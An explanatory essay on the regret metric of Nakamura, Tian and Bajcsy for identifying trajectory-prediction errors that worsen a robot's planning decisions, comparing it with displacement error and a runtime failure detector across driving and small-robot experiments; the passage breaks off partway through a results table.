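# The regret metric of Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy for finding prediction errors that harm a robot's decisions

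## Why do some prediction errors matter to a robot and others not?

A robot that moves among people, such as a self-driving car or a machine carrying parts across a factory floor, has to act on forecasts of what those people will do next. Many wrong forecasts do no harm, because the robot would have done the same thing with a right one, but a few lead to a collision. In *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024) proposed a way to find the harmful ones automatically in a robot's records. Their measure is regret, which is how much worse the robot's action was than the best action in hindsight. They start from the premise that the usual measure of a forecast, its distance from what really happened, is a poor guide to how well the robot will act.

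Many such robots have a predictor and a planner. The predictor is a learned model that forecasts how nearby people or vehicles will move, and the planner uses those forecasts to choose the robot's actions. Suppose a car is coming up behind a cyclist. The predictor takes the map and the recent positions of everyone in the scene, and returns the cyclist's likely path over the next few seconds. The planner checks the car's options (pass, hang back, brake) against that path and picks one. The car drives the first stretch of the plan, then repeats the process with new positions from its sensors. The cyclist also reacts to the car, perhaps by moving towards the kerb when it pulls out. Nakamura and colleagues assume a predictor that can allow for this, because it also accepts a candidate path for the robot as input and forecasts what the others would do if the robot took it.

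### Equal errors, different plans

Researchers usually grade a predictor by displacement error. Let d₁, …, d_T be the distances between the predicted and true positions at T future moments. The average displacement error is ADE = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T) / T, and the final displacement error is FDE = d_T.

Suppose the cyclist in fact rides straight on. Forecast A puts her 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres too far left, into the car's path, at one, two and three seconds. Forecast B puts her too far right, towards the pavement, by the same amounts. The car brakes and stays behind her with forecast A, but passes her with forecast B, as it would have done with a perfect forecast. Both forecasts have an ADE of 1.0 metre and an FDE of 1.5 metres, even though only forecast A changed the car's plan.

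Public competitions nevertheless rank predictors by these numbers, and the margins have become tiny. On the leaderboard for Waymo's driving data, according to Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, 8 centimetres separate the top twenty entries. The competitions are open-loop: the predictor forecasts a fixed recording, and nothing it outputs can alter what the recorded people do. In a closed-loop test the robot acts on the forecasts and others react to it. (Some simulators stop halfway, letting the car act while the surrounding traffic replays a recording.)

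Nakamura and colleagues open with three driving scenes in which the predictor is wrong. In the first, it predicts that parked cars will turn, and the robot drives no worse as a result. In the second, it predicts that a stranded truck will move, and a collision follows. In the third, it predicts that neighbouring cars will change lanes, and the robot drives inefficiently to avoid manoeuvres that never happen. All three are component-level errors, meaning mistakes by the predictor judged in isolation. The second and third are also system-level failures, meaning prediction mistakes that make the robot act worse, whether by crashing or by wasting time.

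Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy classify most earlier methods for catching bad predictions as component-level, including a 2020 paper on confidence-aware prediction that Bajcsy co-wrote and a similar 2023 paper of Nakamura's. In that approach, the robot keeps revising how much to trust its model of a person. It becomes more cautious when the person stops behaving as the model predicts, whether or not the mismatch affects anything the robot is about to do. Calling this component-level is a little harsh, since the caution does reach the planner.

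### Why not train on every error?

In *System-Level Anomalies*, a lecture for her course on the safety of embodied AI, Bajcsy argues against training a robot's predictor on every mistake it makes. Deployed robots keep logging data, and the way people interact with them shifts over time, so the dataset keeps growing. The predictor cannot grow with it, because the planner needs forecasts quickly and a fast model has limited capacity. Keeping only the scenes with prediction errors shrinks the dataset, but training on those "may still waste capacity on learning irrelevant behaviors", such as what parked cars do. The alternative is to keep only the errors that harmed the robot's decisions.

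There is good evidence that a predictor's speed affects how well a robot drives. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, ran eight predictors in a driving simulator and scored the resulting driving from 0 to 1 on safety, comfort and efficiency. When the simulation ran in real time, a simple predictor that assumes everyone keeps a constant velocity, and takes one millisecond to run, scored 0.753. HiVT, a neural network that takes 24 milliseconds, scored 0.616. When they slowed the simulation thirtyfold, so that the planner had time to spare, HiVT rose to 0.753, while the constant-velocity predictor rose only slightly, to 0.761.

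The part about capacity is harder to judge. Bouzidi and colleagues cut a leading predictor from 65.2 million parameters to 9.3 million and shrank two others less drastically. Driving performance with the smaller models was sometimes as good as with the originals, or better. This result is consistent with two explanations. The large models may have been using their extra capacity for accuracy that no planner needed, which is Bajcsy's point. Or the small models may have had enough capacity for all the predictions, in which case capacity never limited the models and choosing the training data carefully saves computing time more than it saves model capacity.

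### Earlier versions of the idea

Ivanovic and Pavone made the same complaint about displacement error in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021), before the regret metric was introduced. They compared two forecasts of a vehicle approaching the robot head-on, much like the two for the cyclist. The vehicle veers into the robot's path in one forecast and steers away in the other, but both have an ADE of 0.075 and an FDE of 0.15. They then used examples of driving to learn a cost function, which adds up penalties for things like straying from the goal or coming close to others, and computed how steeply the cost changes when the forecast changes. This sensitivity was 0.90 for the forecast that veers in and 0.21 for the other. They used such sensitivities to weight ordinary errors, so that an error counts for more when the vehicle's forecast has more effect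 on the cost.

They also insisted that a metric should not depend on any one planner, since practitioners use different ones and a planner may favour predictors whose output suits it. The regret metric does depend on the planner, because it scores each decision by the criteria the robot's own planner uses. That makes it less portable, but it ties the score to the robot that made the mistake.

The terms "system" and "component" come from *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), a position paper about robots facing conditions unlike their training data. In its example, a delivery drone may well crash if its camera software misses a nearby tree, but is unlikely to crash if the software misses an unfamiliar bird far away. Sinha and colleagues also asked which of the data collected by robot fleets engineers should select for retraining.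 Accidents are too rare to rely on, so they suggested looking for inputs on which the model is most uncertain. But a model's uncertainty describes only that component, and doesn't show whether its errors would affect the whole system. The regret metric of Nakamura and colleagues can be read as filling that gap, because it identifies prediction errors that harm the robot's decisions.

Tran and colleagues agree that a predictor's accuracy on recorded data does not track how well the car drives, but they explain the mismatch differently. With the more sophisticated of their two planners, higher error on the recorded data went with better driving. But when they measured ADE in the simulator, with the car driving on each predictor's output, lower error was strongly associated with better driving. They attribute 77.0 percent of the mismatch for one planner and 70.3 percent for the other to this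 change of setting. The setting matters because a predictor affects how the car drives, which changes how others drive and therefore what there is to predict.

They also tried counting only errors about road users who might affect the car's plan, which comes closer to testing whether some errors matter more than others. This changed the correlation coefficient between accuracy and driving by 0.17 and 0.20, compared with 0.77 and 1.16 for the change of setting. Much of the problem with displacement error may therefore come from the setting in which people measure it. The comparison is not conclusive, because filtering by road user would still treat the two forecasts for the cyclist alike. But the regret metric helps with both the unequal importance of errors and the setting of measurement, because it works on logs of the robot's own closed-loop driving.

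### Does better prediction make a better robot?

The cleanest test of the premise, in *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026), uses a simulated agent and no people. The agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on an eight-by-eight grid. Six of the twelve numbers describing this world matter to the task, and six are distractions, such as an object that wanders about. The agent's planner used a model of the world with noise added either to the relevant numbers or mostly to the distractions. With two models whose total error differed by 1 percent, the agent reached the goal in 97 percent and 37 percent of attempts. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was only −0.25 for total error, but −0.84 for error on the relevant numbers. Even errors in the relevant numbers did no harm until they were large enough to put the agent in the wrong cell. This is strong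 evidence that overall accuracy can be a poor guide to performance when some errors matter more than others. It doesn't show how often this happens around real people, where researchers aren't given a list of which facts are relevant.

Results with real people are less clear. Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023), in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, found that a robot in a lab crowd performed no differently with a learned predictor than with the constant-velocity assumption. In a larger successor study, *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026), 80 participants in Michigan and Toulouse built block towers in pairs while a robot crossed the same 3.5-metre-square space. Each pair met the robot under five conditions. The robot ignored people in one condition, and in the others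 it assumed that they would stand still, assumed that they would move at constant velocity, or used one of two more elaborate predictors.

Lower ADE was associated with lower human-robot team productivity at both sites. It was also associated with smoother walking by participants, but not with any significant change in their discomfort. Teams were more productive with the robot that ignored people than with either elaborate predictor, though participants found that robot less comfortable than one of the two. Among forecasts of nearly equal ADE, errors in walking speed and directness still varied widely. A forecast that has someone walking too slowly can send the robot across in front of them, yet its ADE is the same as that of a harmless error of equal size.

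I would not stretch this to "accuracy is useless", and the numbers say why.

The lowest average error at either site was 0.93 metres, in a room 3.5 metres across, so every predictor was rather poor. The robot also never exceeded 0.3 metres per second, which is slow enough for people to step around it. A much better predictor or a faster robot might have produced a different result.

*Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) compared ADE with driving performance on 9,059 scenes from a real-world dataset, using one planner and three learned predictors. With the sign of ADE flipped so that a higher number means a better forecast, the correlation was between −0.34 and −0.40, so the car tended to drive worse in scenes that were forecast more accurately. The better forecasts probably did not cause the worse driving. Each correlation was computed across scenes for a single predictor,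 and slow traffic is easy to forecast but also keeps the car slow, which lowers its efficiency score. Still, the results show that ADE cannot pick out the scenes where the car drives badly, which is what Nakamura and colleagues want a metric to do.

Another way to test whether prediction errors matter is to give the planner perfect predictions. In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) ran four planning systems with their usual learned forecasts, with the true future motion of other road users, and with no forecasts. They scored the driving from 0 to 100 on Val14, a benchmark of 1,118 mostly ordinary scenes, and on interPlan, a set of 80 difficult ones. In the simulations below, other vehicles react to the car.

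| Planning system | Val14: learned | Val14: perfect | Val14: none | interPlan: learned | interPlan: perfect | interPlan: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTPP | 68.23 | 64.04 | 54.81 | 37.27 | 25.12 | 21.72 |
| GameFormer | 34.98 | 34.82 | 26.71 | 4.10 | 3.28 | 3.28 |
| GameFormer + DIPP | 80.95 | 81.15 | 51.14 | 21.26 | 19.00 | 13.19 |
| DIPP | 77.65 | 79.02 | 56.86 | 21.25 | 12.90 | 13.07 |

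Perfect forecasts raised scores by at most about a point on the ordinary scenes and lowered every score on the difficult ones. Distelzweig and colleagues blame the planners, which fail to exploit the forecasts and often have no good manoeuvre among their options. This makes it harder to trace bad driving back to bad prediction. Nakamura and colleagues assume a planner that is optimal by its own standards, and when the planner is not, a robot can act badly even if the forecast is entirely right.

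In the columns without forecasts, every system scored at least eight points lower on the ordinary scenes. A simpler planner in the same study, which assumes that everyone else moves at constant velocity, fell from 92.28 to 40.33 without that assumption. A rough forecast therefore helps these planners a great deal, but refining it further may help them little. Once a forecast is roughly right, its other qualities can matter more than further accuracy. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) reports that the best long-horizon driving in *nuPlan*, a simulator built on recorded driving, came from a predictor with worse point accuracy but better calibrated probabilities.

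Researchers disagree about which scenes most need accurate predictions. Da and colleagues give accuracy the most weight in simple scenes, such as steady highway traffic, and prefer predictions that cover a wide range of possible futures at busy junctions. Nakamura and colleagues found that accuracy correlated with driving performance only in the scenes where mispredictions had most harmed the robot's performance.

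## How does the metric turn regret into a score?

Nakamura and colleagues score a decision after the event, when the log contains everyone's real movements. They put those movements in place of the forecast and work out how each of the robot's options would have fared. The options are the candidate actions, the finite set of trajectories among which the planner chose. Let R(a) be the reward that the planner's own criteria give to candidate a in the light of what people really did, and let â be the action the robot took. Then

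reward regret = max R(a) − R(â),

where the maximum runs over all the candidates. The paper calls this canonical regret. It is zero if the robot took the best candidate, and otherwise it is the reward the robot missed.

In the cyclist example, the regret with forecast A is the reward the car lost by staying behind her instead of passing. With forecast B it is zero, because the car passed her anyway. Bajcsy draws the same contrast in slides for another lecture, the Intent Robotics Lab's *Retrospective & frontiers*, between a robot that "should have slowed down" and one that would have done the same thing in hindsight.

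### From rewards to probabilities

Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy went beyond the reward gap for two reasons. First, some planners have no reward function R, such as generative planners, which are neural networks that have learned from examples to produce plausible trajectories. Second, equal reward gaps may not be equally bad in different scenes. A car in gridlock can reach a different range of rewards from a car on an open road, and it is very hard to write one reward function under which a gap of ten points is equally bad in both.

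They therefore replaced rewards with probabilities. Generalized regret, Equation 3 in the published paper, is

generalized regret = max P(a) − P(â),

where P(a) is the probability of candidate a given what the other people really did. For a planner without rewards, P has to be estimated from the trajectories it generates. For a planner with rewards, the paper uses the Luce choice rule (Equation 4):

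P(a) = exp(R(a)) / Σ exp(R(b)),

where the sum runs over all the candidates b. If one candidate's reward is one unit higher than another's, it is e times as probable as the other, or about 2.7 times. The probabilities add up to one, so the score always lies between 0 and 1.

Psychologists use this rule to describe people who usually, but not always, choose the better option. In the driving experiments, P(a) is better understood as action a's share of the total after exponentiating the rewards. It is not how often the car would take that action, because the planner does not choose at random.

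A robot replans many times during an encounter, and each replanning step gets its own score. Nakamura and colleagues rank scenes by the average of these scores over a 20-second simulation. They also write the scene score as a sum, which gives the same order when all scenes have the same number of steps. Averaging can rank a long stretch of slightly poor driving above a brief disaster. If a car replans twenty times, one step scoring 0.7 and nineteen scoring zero average 0.035, so that scene ranks below one that scores 0.05 at every step. In the appendix, they try a variant that ranks each scene by its worst step, which would reverse that order.

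### What makes a score high?

The paper illustrates the change of scale with two driving scenes. The reward regret is 11.4 in a scene where a stopped truck blocks the way and 11.7 in a scene at an intersection. The generalized regrets are 0.56 and 0.34, so the nearly equal scores become clearly different, and the truck scene now ranks higher.

Some algebra shows where the difference comes from. Let r be the reward regret and p the probability of the best action. Under the Luce rule the executed action has probability p × exp(−r), and therefore

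generalized regret = p × (1 − exp(−r)).

If the reported figures each describe a single decision, r is so large that the bracket is practically 1. The executed action was about 90,000 times less probable than the best one in the truck scene, and about 120,000 times less probable at the intersection. Both scores are then almost exactly p. They reflect how far the best action stood out from the other candidates, and say next to nothing about how bad the executed action was. With the truck, all the other candidates together had about 0.8 times the weight of the best one. At the intersection they had about 1.9 times its weight. (If the figures are totals over many steps, they can't be unpicked in this way, but the formula still holds at each step.)

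The following candidate sets are invented, and the scores are simply arithmetic from the paper's two equations.

| Rewards of the other candidates | Reward of the executed action | Reward regret | Generalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −1 | −11.4 | 11.4 | 0.73 |
| 0, −1 | −30 | 30 | 0.73 |
| 0, 0, 0 | −11.4 | 11.4 | 0.33 |
| 0, 0, 0 | −30 | 30 | 0.33 |
| 0, 0, 0, −1 | −11.4 | 11.4 | 0.30 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.46 |

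Making the executed action far worse, from −11.4 to −30, barely changes the score. Adding two copies of the best action to the first set cuts the score from 0.73 to 0.30, although the robot's action and its result are unchanged. In the last row, a robot that gave up one point of reward scores higher than a robot that gave up thirty points and had three equally good alternatives.

Nakamura and colleagues wanted the score to level off so that collisions, with their huge penalties, would not crowd every other kind of bad decision out of the ranking. But the bracket already reaches 0.993 at a reward regret of 5, so a scrape and a serious crash get almost the same score if both have a regret above 5. The score also falls when the robot has more good alternatives, which is harder to defend, because missing three good options is not obviously a smaller mistake than missing one.

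The sensitivity to copies is a known weakness of the Luce rule. The rule follows from Luce's axiom that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. Bobu and colleagues (2020) give an example with trajectories in *LESS is More*. A person can walk round an obstacle on the left or the right, and the two paths are equally good, so each has probability 0.5. Adding two more paths on the right that hardly differ from the first lowers the probability of going left to 0.25, though the person still faces essentially the same choice. The paper's corrected rule accounts for how similar the options are, and in a user study it explained people's behaviour better than the Luce rule.

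That correction would not be enough for the regret metric. Even if near-copies shared the probability of a single option, each would have only a fraction of it, and the maximum in Equation 3 is taken over individual trajectories. The metric would have to add together the probabilities of similar trajectories before the comparison.

Near-copies are also likely in the driving experiments, because of how the planner builds its candidates. According to *Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* (Chen, Karkus and colleagues, 2023), the planner samples end points from a fixed set of acceleration and steering values, and from along and near the centres of lanes. It joins the car's present position to each end point with a smooth curve, discards curves the car could not drive, and repeats the process from the end of each remaining curve. If a branching point has too many branches,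 it drops some at random. Trajectories can therefore share their first stretch and differ only later. A junction may also offer more lanes to sample from than a blocked road does, which would lower the junction's scores for reasons unrelated to the driving. Whether this contributed to the 0.34 at the intersection is unknown, but re-running the metric with a different random sample of candidates would show how much the scores depend on the sample.

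### The lane change and the deer

The first preprint, *A General Calibrated Regret Metric for Detecting and Mitigating Human-Robot Interaction Failures*, used a different example to argue for using probabilities instead of rewards. A car can go straight or change lanes, and changing lanes costs a small amount of effort, d. On an empty road, the car changes lanes for no reason, so its reward regret is d. On another road, the car goes straight despite a deer ahead and incurs a penalty of 100, so its reward regret is 100 − d. Both decisions were poor for their circumstances, but reward regret would rank the deer scene far above the lane change. The preprint states that generalized regret is about 1 − d in both scenes, so they rank about equally.

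For the empty road this is wrong. With two actions whose rewards differ by g, the Luce rule gives

generalized regret = (1 − exp(−g)) / (1 + exp(−g)) = tanh(g/2),

which for a small gap is about g/2. If d is 0.01, the needless lane change scores 0.005 and not 0.99, while the deer scores almost exactly 1. The gap between the scenes has shrunk, from a factor of about 10,000 in reward regret to a factor of 200, but the lane change would still sit near the bottom of the ranking. The published paper uses the truck and the intersection instead.

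The preprint's conclusion would hold if the rewards were in different units. If every reward were multiplied by 1,000, the lane change would reduce the reward by 10, which gives a score of 0.9999. The planner would still make the same choices, because Chen and colleagues have it minimise expected cost, and multiplying all costs by the same number does not change which plan has the lowest expected cost. The regret scores do change, though. In the first row of the table above, dividing all the rewards by ten lowers the score from 0.73 to 0.31, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 1.00.

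Versions of the Luce rule often multiply the rewards by a constant that researchers can fit to data. Equation 4 has no such constant, so the scale an engineer chooses for the reward function has the same effect. If the rewards are scaled down, only large mistakes register, while scaling them up enough makes even a trivial departure from a unique best action score close to 1. Using probabilities therefore still requires a well-scaled reward, although it caps the influence of very large penalties. The choice between the two kinds of regret may not have mattered much in the driving experiments, where they selected sets of scenes that overlapped by 95 percent.

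### What if people would have reacted differently?

Both kinds of regret hold people's recorded actions fixed while changing the robot's. Suppose the car pulls out to pass, and the cyclist moves towards the kerb in response. The metric then scores every other candidate, including staying behind her, as if she would have moved over anyway. A fast, close pass could look safe in hindsight only because she had already made room. Conversely, if the car waits at a merge and another driver takes the gap, merging looks in hindsight as if it would have caused a collision, even if that driver would have let the car in. This fits poorly with a robot whose predictor accounts for people's reactions during planning, because the metric ignores how they would have reacted to the other candidates.

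Theorists of learning in repeated games had already identified this problem. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argue that standard regret loses much of its meaning when the opponent reacts to the player's moves. It compares the player's result with an impossible situation, in which the player makes different moves but the opponent still responds to the original ones. In one of their proofs, an opponent punishes a particular first move in every later round, whatever the player does next. The player's standard regret is zero because, in each round, no other move would have reduced that round's loss, even though a different first move would have avoided all the losses.

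Something similar could happen on the road if a car edges into a busy junction and everyone stops. From then on, all the car's candidates do about equally badly against the stationary traffic in the log, so its regret is low. Even the decision to edge in may look harmless, because the metric scores waiting against traffic that has stopped.

Arora and colleagues propose policy regret instead, which compares the player's loss with the loss it would have had if the opponent had responded to the other moves. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) calls this the natural benchmark for opponents who adapt strategically. It is hard to compute for a robot, since a log shows only how people responded to the action the robot took. Chen and colleagues face the same difficulty when training predictors. Using the predictor to supply the missing reactions would mean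 relying on the model whose errors the metric is meant to find. Holding people's behaviour fixed is a reasonable and common solution. Wang, Fang and Zhang (2025), in *Heterogeneous Decision Making in Mixed Traffic*, define an automated vehicle's regret with the human driver's actions fixed, even though the driver in their model responds to the vehicle.

Jingyu Wang's *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (2026) uses the same kind of measure more cautiously. Wang compared a planner's choices under two versions of a forecast on 1,400 recorded scenes, and computed regret as the cost of the chosen trajectory against the recorded traffic minus the lowest cost on the same route. Because recorded traffic cannot react to a different action, Wang treats the results as a secondary diagnostic that cannot establish closed-loop safety. With the planner's sharper setting and six seconds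 of recorded traffic, the two versions' average regrets differed by 0.34 cost units for predictors trained on 1,000 scenes and by 0.87 for those trained on 5,000. With only the first two seconds, the differences were 0.02 and 0.01.

Almost all of the difference therefore came from later in the recordings, when other drivers would have had the most time to respond. Wang points out that many recorded tracks end early, which is another reason to distrust the later data.

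Nakamura and colleagues have one advantage over Wang. Their robot carried out the action it is scored on, so the recorded reactions to that action are real and only the alternatives are hypothetical. The other vehicles in their simulator also respond to the robot, so they could have gone back to a high-regret moment, made the car take the supposedly better action, and let the traffic react. This would have directly tested the fixed-behaviour assumption, at least for simulated drivers.

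### Is the forecast to blame?

Regret measures how a decision turned out. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy assume that the planner is optimal under its own objective, so a poor action must come from a poor forecast. Without this assumption, regret would not measure prediction failure.

Chen and colleagues prove that the planner in the driving experiments finds the best plan within the tree of trajectories it has sampled, given the predicted futures. But a better manoeuvre may be missing from the tree, perhaps because the random pruning removed it. *From Proxy Learning to Driving Decisions* (Wu, 2026) splits total regret into two parts. Support regret is the difference in value between the best trajectory in some wider comparison set and the best among the planner's candidates. Selection regret is the difference in value between that best candidate and the trajectory the planner selected.

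Generalized regret compares the executed action only with the planner's candidates, so it can detect only selection regret. If every candidate ends in a collision and the robot takes the least bad one, its regret is zero and the scene falls to the bottom of the ranking. Wu proves that scoring the same candidates better can reduce selection regret but never support regret. Wu tested a planner with 32 proposals per scene but could not determine the size of the support regret, because there was no wider set of trajectories to compare the proposals with. Engineers would face the same problem with the robot's logs unless they generated extra trajectories.

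Even selection regret doesn't always come from a bad forecast. Suppose the predictor correctly gives the cyclist a 5 percent chance of swerving. Passing her has a reward of 0 if she rides straight on and −10 if she swerves, while staying behind has a reward of −1 either way. The average reward for passing is −0.5, so the car should pass. If she then swerves, the reward regret is 9 and the generalized regret is almost 1, even though neither the predictor nor the planner made a mistake.

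A sensible plan can also look wasteful in hindsight because it kept the car's options open. Chen and colleagues describe a car trying to pass a neighbouring car that may be about to change lanes. It edges forward, monitors the other car, and then either brakes or passes. Once the log shows that the other car stayed in its lane, passing immediately looks better, but that information wasn't available when the plan was chosen.

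Nakamura and colleagues consider it an advantage that their metric catches risky decisions that turned out badly. They contrast it with a method that Alec Farid and colleagues published in 2023, which flags an outcome only if it was much worse than the predictor had led the planner to expect. If a robot takes a risk that the predictor had foreseen and the outcome is bad, Farid's method may not flag it. The regret metric gives it a high score as long as a better action was available. This helps in finding bad outcomes, but it is a drawback in finding bad forecasts, because the forecast in such a case may have been sound. To tell bad luck from a bad predictor, engineers would have to check whether cyclists with a predicted 5 percent chance of swerving do swerve about one time in twenty, which takes many scenes.

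## Does the metric find the failures that matter?

Nakamura and colleagues tested the metric on a simulated car in traffic and on a small wheeled robot that met a person. Only the car's planner has a reward function, so the tests cover both ways of getting the probabilities used to compute generalized regret.

### The driving simulation

The car's predictor came from *AgentFormer* (2021), which introduced a neural network that jointly models how everyone moves over time and how they affect one another. Nakamura and colleagues trained a version that also takes the car's candidate path as input. They trained it on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving logs from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. They paired the predictor with Chen and colleagues' tree-structured planner, which uses a hand-tuned reward with terms for avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, reaching the goal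 and comfort.

The other vehicles came from *BITS* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a simulator built by imitating real driving logs. Each simulated vehicle samples several short-term destinations from a learned map of where human drivers tend to go, and a second network plans a path to each. The vehicle forecasts its neighbours' movements and takes the path with the lowest penalty for hitting something or leaving the road. It repeats this choice as the scene unfolds, so it can react to the car.

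Nakamura and colleagues started the simulator from 100 nuScenes scenes held out of the training data. Four contained no other vehicles, leaving 96 usable scenes of 20 seconds each. The maps and starting positions came from real logs, but everything after the first moment was simulated, and no human drivers took part in the interactions that the metric scored.

The predictor was trained on human drivers but then had to forecast simulated ones. In the first preprint, its average displacement error (ADE) was 0.37 on ordinary nuScenes data and above 0.6 on the simulated scenes, which the preprint attributes to the difference between human and simulated driving. Some high-regret scenes may therefore show a car that failed to anticipate simulated drivers but might have coped with human ones.

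It is hard to say how many, because Xu and colleagues could measure realism only indirectly, for instance by comparing the simulated vehicles' speeds with recorded ones. In their tests on nuScenes scenes, 6.6 percent of the simulated vehicles crashed or left the road. Their evaluation did not check whether the vehicles obeyed traffic lights or kept to the correct side of the road. They simulated only vehicles, so the driving results do not cover cyclists or pedestrians.

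### The twenty worst scenes

Nakamura and colleagues ranked the 96 scenes by generalized regret, by reward regret and by ADE, and compared the top 20 on each list. The two regret lists had 19 scenes in common, but the ADE list had only 7 in common with them.

An overlap of seven scenes is close to what chance would produce. Two lists of 20 drawn at random from 96 scenes would share about four on average, and would share seven or more about 8 percent of the time. An engineer who used ADE to look for high-regret scenes would have done little better than picking scenes at random. In one scene that only ADE selected, most of the error concerned a vehicle in another lane that could not have affected the car.

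Using the same planner and simulator, Chen and colleagues had already found that a predictor with a higher ADE can lead to less time in collision. The least accurate of their three learned predictors had an ADE of 0.67, twice AgentFormer's 0.33, but the car spent 0.46 percent of the time in collision when it used that predictor and 0.97 percent when it used AgentFormer.

A small overlap shows that two metrics disagree, but not which one is right. To find out, someone would have to watch the scenes without seeing the scores and label those in which a bad forecast made the car drive worse. Nakamura and colleagues report no such labels. The scenes they describe support their case but are a few examples from a much longer list.

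The closest thing to an outside check is in the preprint's results for the original predictor, before retraining. When the researchers reran the simulation from 20 held-out scenes, the car's collision cost averaged 10.8 in the three high-regret scenes and 0.4 in the other 17. The predictor's ADE on the recordings of those scenes was almost the same for both groups, at 0.64 and 0.61. So regret separated the scenes with high collision costs from the rest, and ADE hardly did. This is encouraging, but three scenes are very few, and the check is partly circular because regret is computed from a reward that also includes collision penalties.

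The 95 percent overlap between the two regrets is not independent confirmation either, because both use the same rewards and candidate actions and hold other people's movements fixed. If the reward were badly tuned, both lists could be wrong in the same way.

Generalized regret and reward regret each selected one scene that the other did not. The scene that generalized regret alone selected was a safety-critical failure, while the one that reward regret alone selected was merely inefficient. Nakamura and colleagues take this as evidence that probabilities make different situations easier to compare.

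One swapped scene is weak evidence for that. With 19 scenes in common, the two that changed places may well have been near the cut-off, where a different random sample of candidate trajectories might have reversed their order. The swap is also the opposite of the preprint's deer example, in which reward regret gave too much weight to danger and too little to inefficiency. Here reward regret selected the inefficient scene over the dangerous one. A poorly scaled reward could cause either problem, but a single scene can't show which is more common.

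### A detector that runs while the car drives

Nakamura and colleagues also compared their metric with the detector from *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2023). That detector checks whether events are turning out much worse for the car than its forecasts implied.

Suppose the car plans to pass the cyclist. The detector takes M sampled forecasts of her path and computes the cost of the car's plan under each one at each future moment. When that moment arrives, it computes the cost again using her actual position. It raises an alarm if the actual cost is higher than nearly all of the M predicted costs. If she swerves towards the car when every forecast had her riding straight, the alarm goes off. If she swerves away, the forecasts were just as wrong, but the detector raises no alarm because the cost is lower than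 predicted.

This design comes with a guarantee about false alarms. In the strictest setting, the alarm goes off only if the real cost is at least as high as all M samples. A cost counts as abnormal if it falls in the top 5 percent of the costs implied by the predictor. For a normal cost to set off the alarm, every sample must be normal too, which has probability 0.95^M. With 59 samples, that is just under 5 percent. Farid and colleagues prove a similar bound for missed alarms, but the two bounds add up to 1, so strengthening one guarantee weakens the other.

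They also had independent labels, which the regret study lacks. They examined plots of predicted and true paths for 2,568 forecasts from simulated driving and, without using the planner's costs, marked 3.5 percent as harmful errors. The detector scored 0.946 on a measure of how reliably it ranks harmful errors above other forecasts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A detector that flags any human behavior to which the predictor gave a low probability scored 0.693.

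That second detector evaluates the predictor in isolation, so the gap is good evidence for the general idea behind the regret metric, though not for regret itself. But harmful errors are so rare that most alarms would be false. At its best setting, Farid's detector raised an alarm on 8.4 percent of the harmless forecasts and missed 7.9 percent of the harmful ones, which means about seven in ten alarms were false.

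In the regret study, the detector labelled all 96 scenes as failures. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the shift from real to simulated driving caused this. The predictor's samples reflect how people drive, so a simulated vehicle can easily do something with a higher cost than any of the samples. Replanning may also have contributed. The detector compares costs on the assumption that the car roughly follows its original plan, but this car kept changing its plan.

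Repeated checking could also explain part of it, if one alarm was enough to label a whole scene. If the checks were independent and each had an 8.4 percent false-alarm rate, 30 checks would produce at least one false alarm 93 percent of the time.

The result shows that the detector was useless for sorting these scenes at the chosen setting, but not that regret finds more of the real failures. Farid and colleagues varied the threshold in their own tests, and Nakamura and colleagues could have ranked scenes by how many alarms each one produced. Comparing the two methods on the 2,568 labelled forecasts would be more informative. This looks feasible because regret needs candidate trajectories, and the car's planner chose from a tree of them in those tests too.

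The two methods were also built for different jobs. Farid and colleagues designed their detector to warn during operation, and it takes less than a tenth of a millisecond because it reuses costs that the planner has already computed. Regret can be computed only afterwards. However, Farid and colleagues also ran their detector on recordings of human drivers to pick out interesting scenes. It flagged between 5 and 6.5 percent of forecasts, while the detector based on unlikely behaviour flagged 58.5 percent.

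### A robot without a reward function

For the second test, Nakamura and colleagues used a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot with a laser scanner and a depth camera. A single generative network is both its predictor and its planner. The network receives the robot's goal and the direction a person is facing, and returns a forecast of the person's path and a planned path for the robot.

The network learned from 10,000 simulated trajectories that followed a few simple rules. In the preprint's version of the task, the robot has two possible goals and the person can walk in three directions. If continuing toward its goal would cause a collision, the robot switches to the other goal 80 percent of the time and otherwise carries on. The person's heading is an unreliable clue to where they will walk, so the planner sometimes predicts wrongly.

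With no rewards to put into the Luce rule, the researchers had to estimate the probability of the robot's path from the network's output. The quantity they need is

P(robot's path | person's path) = P(both paths together) / P(person's path).

In the preprint, Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy draw 100 samples from the planner and smooth them, so that each sample also counts towards nearby paths. They then compare how much of the total lies near the paths that the robot and the person actually took with how much lies near the person's path, whatever the robot does. They repeat this for other robot paths from a fixed list to find the most probable one.

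Suppose the person walks as they really did in 50 of the 100 samples, and the robot turns aside in 40 of those and goes straight in 10. Turning aside then has a probability of 0.8 and going straight 0.2, so a robot that went straight gets a regret of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

The researchers report three interactions with the real robot:

| What the robot predicted | What happened | Generalized regret |
|---|---|---|
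| The person would block its goal | The prediction was right and the robot avoided them | 0.078 |
| The person would go straight | The prediction was wrong but the robot reached its goal safely | 0.053 |
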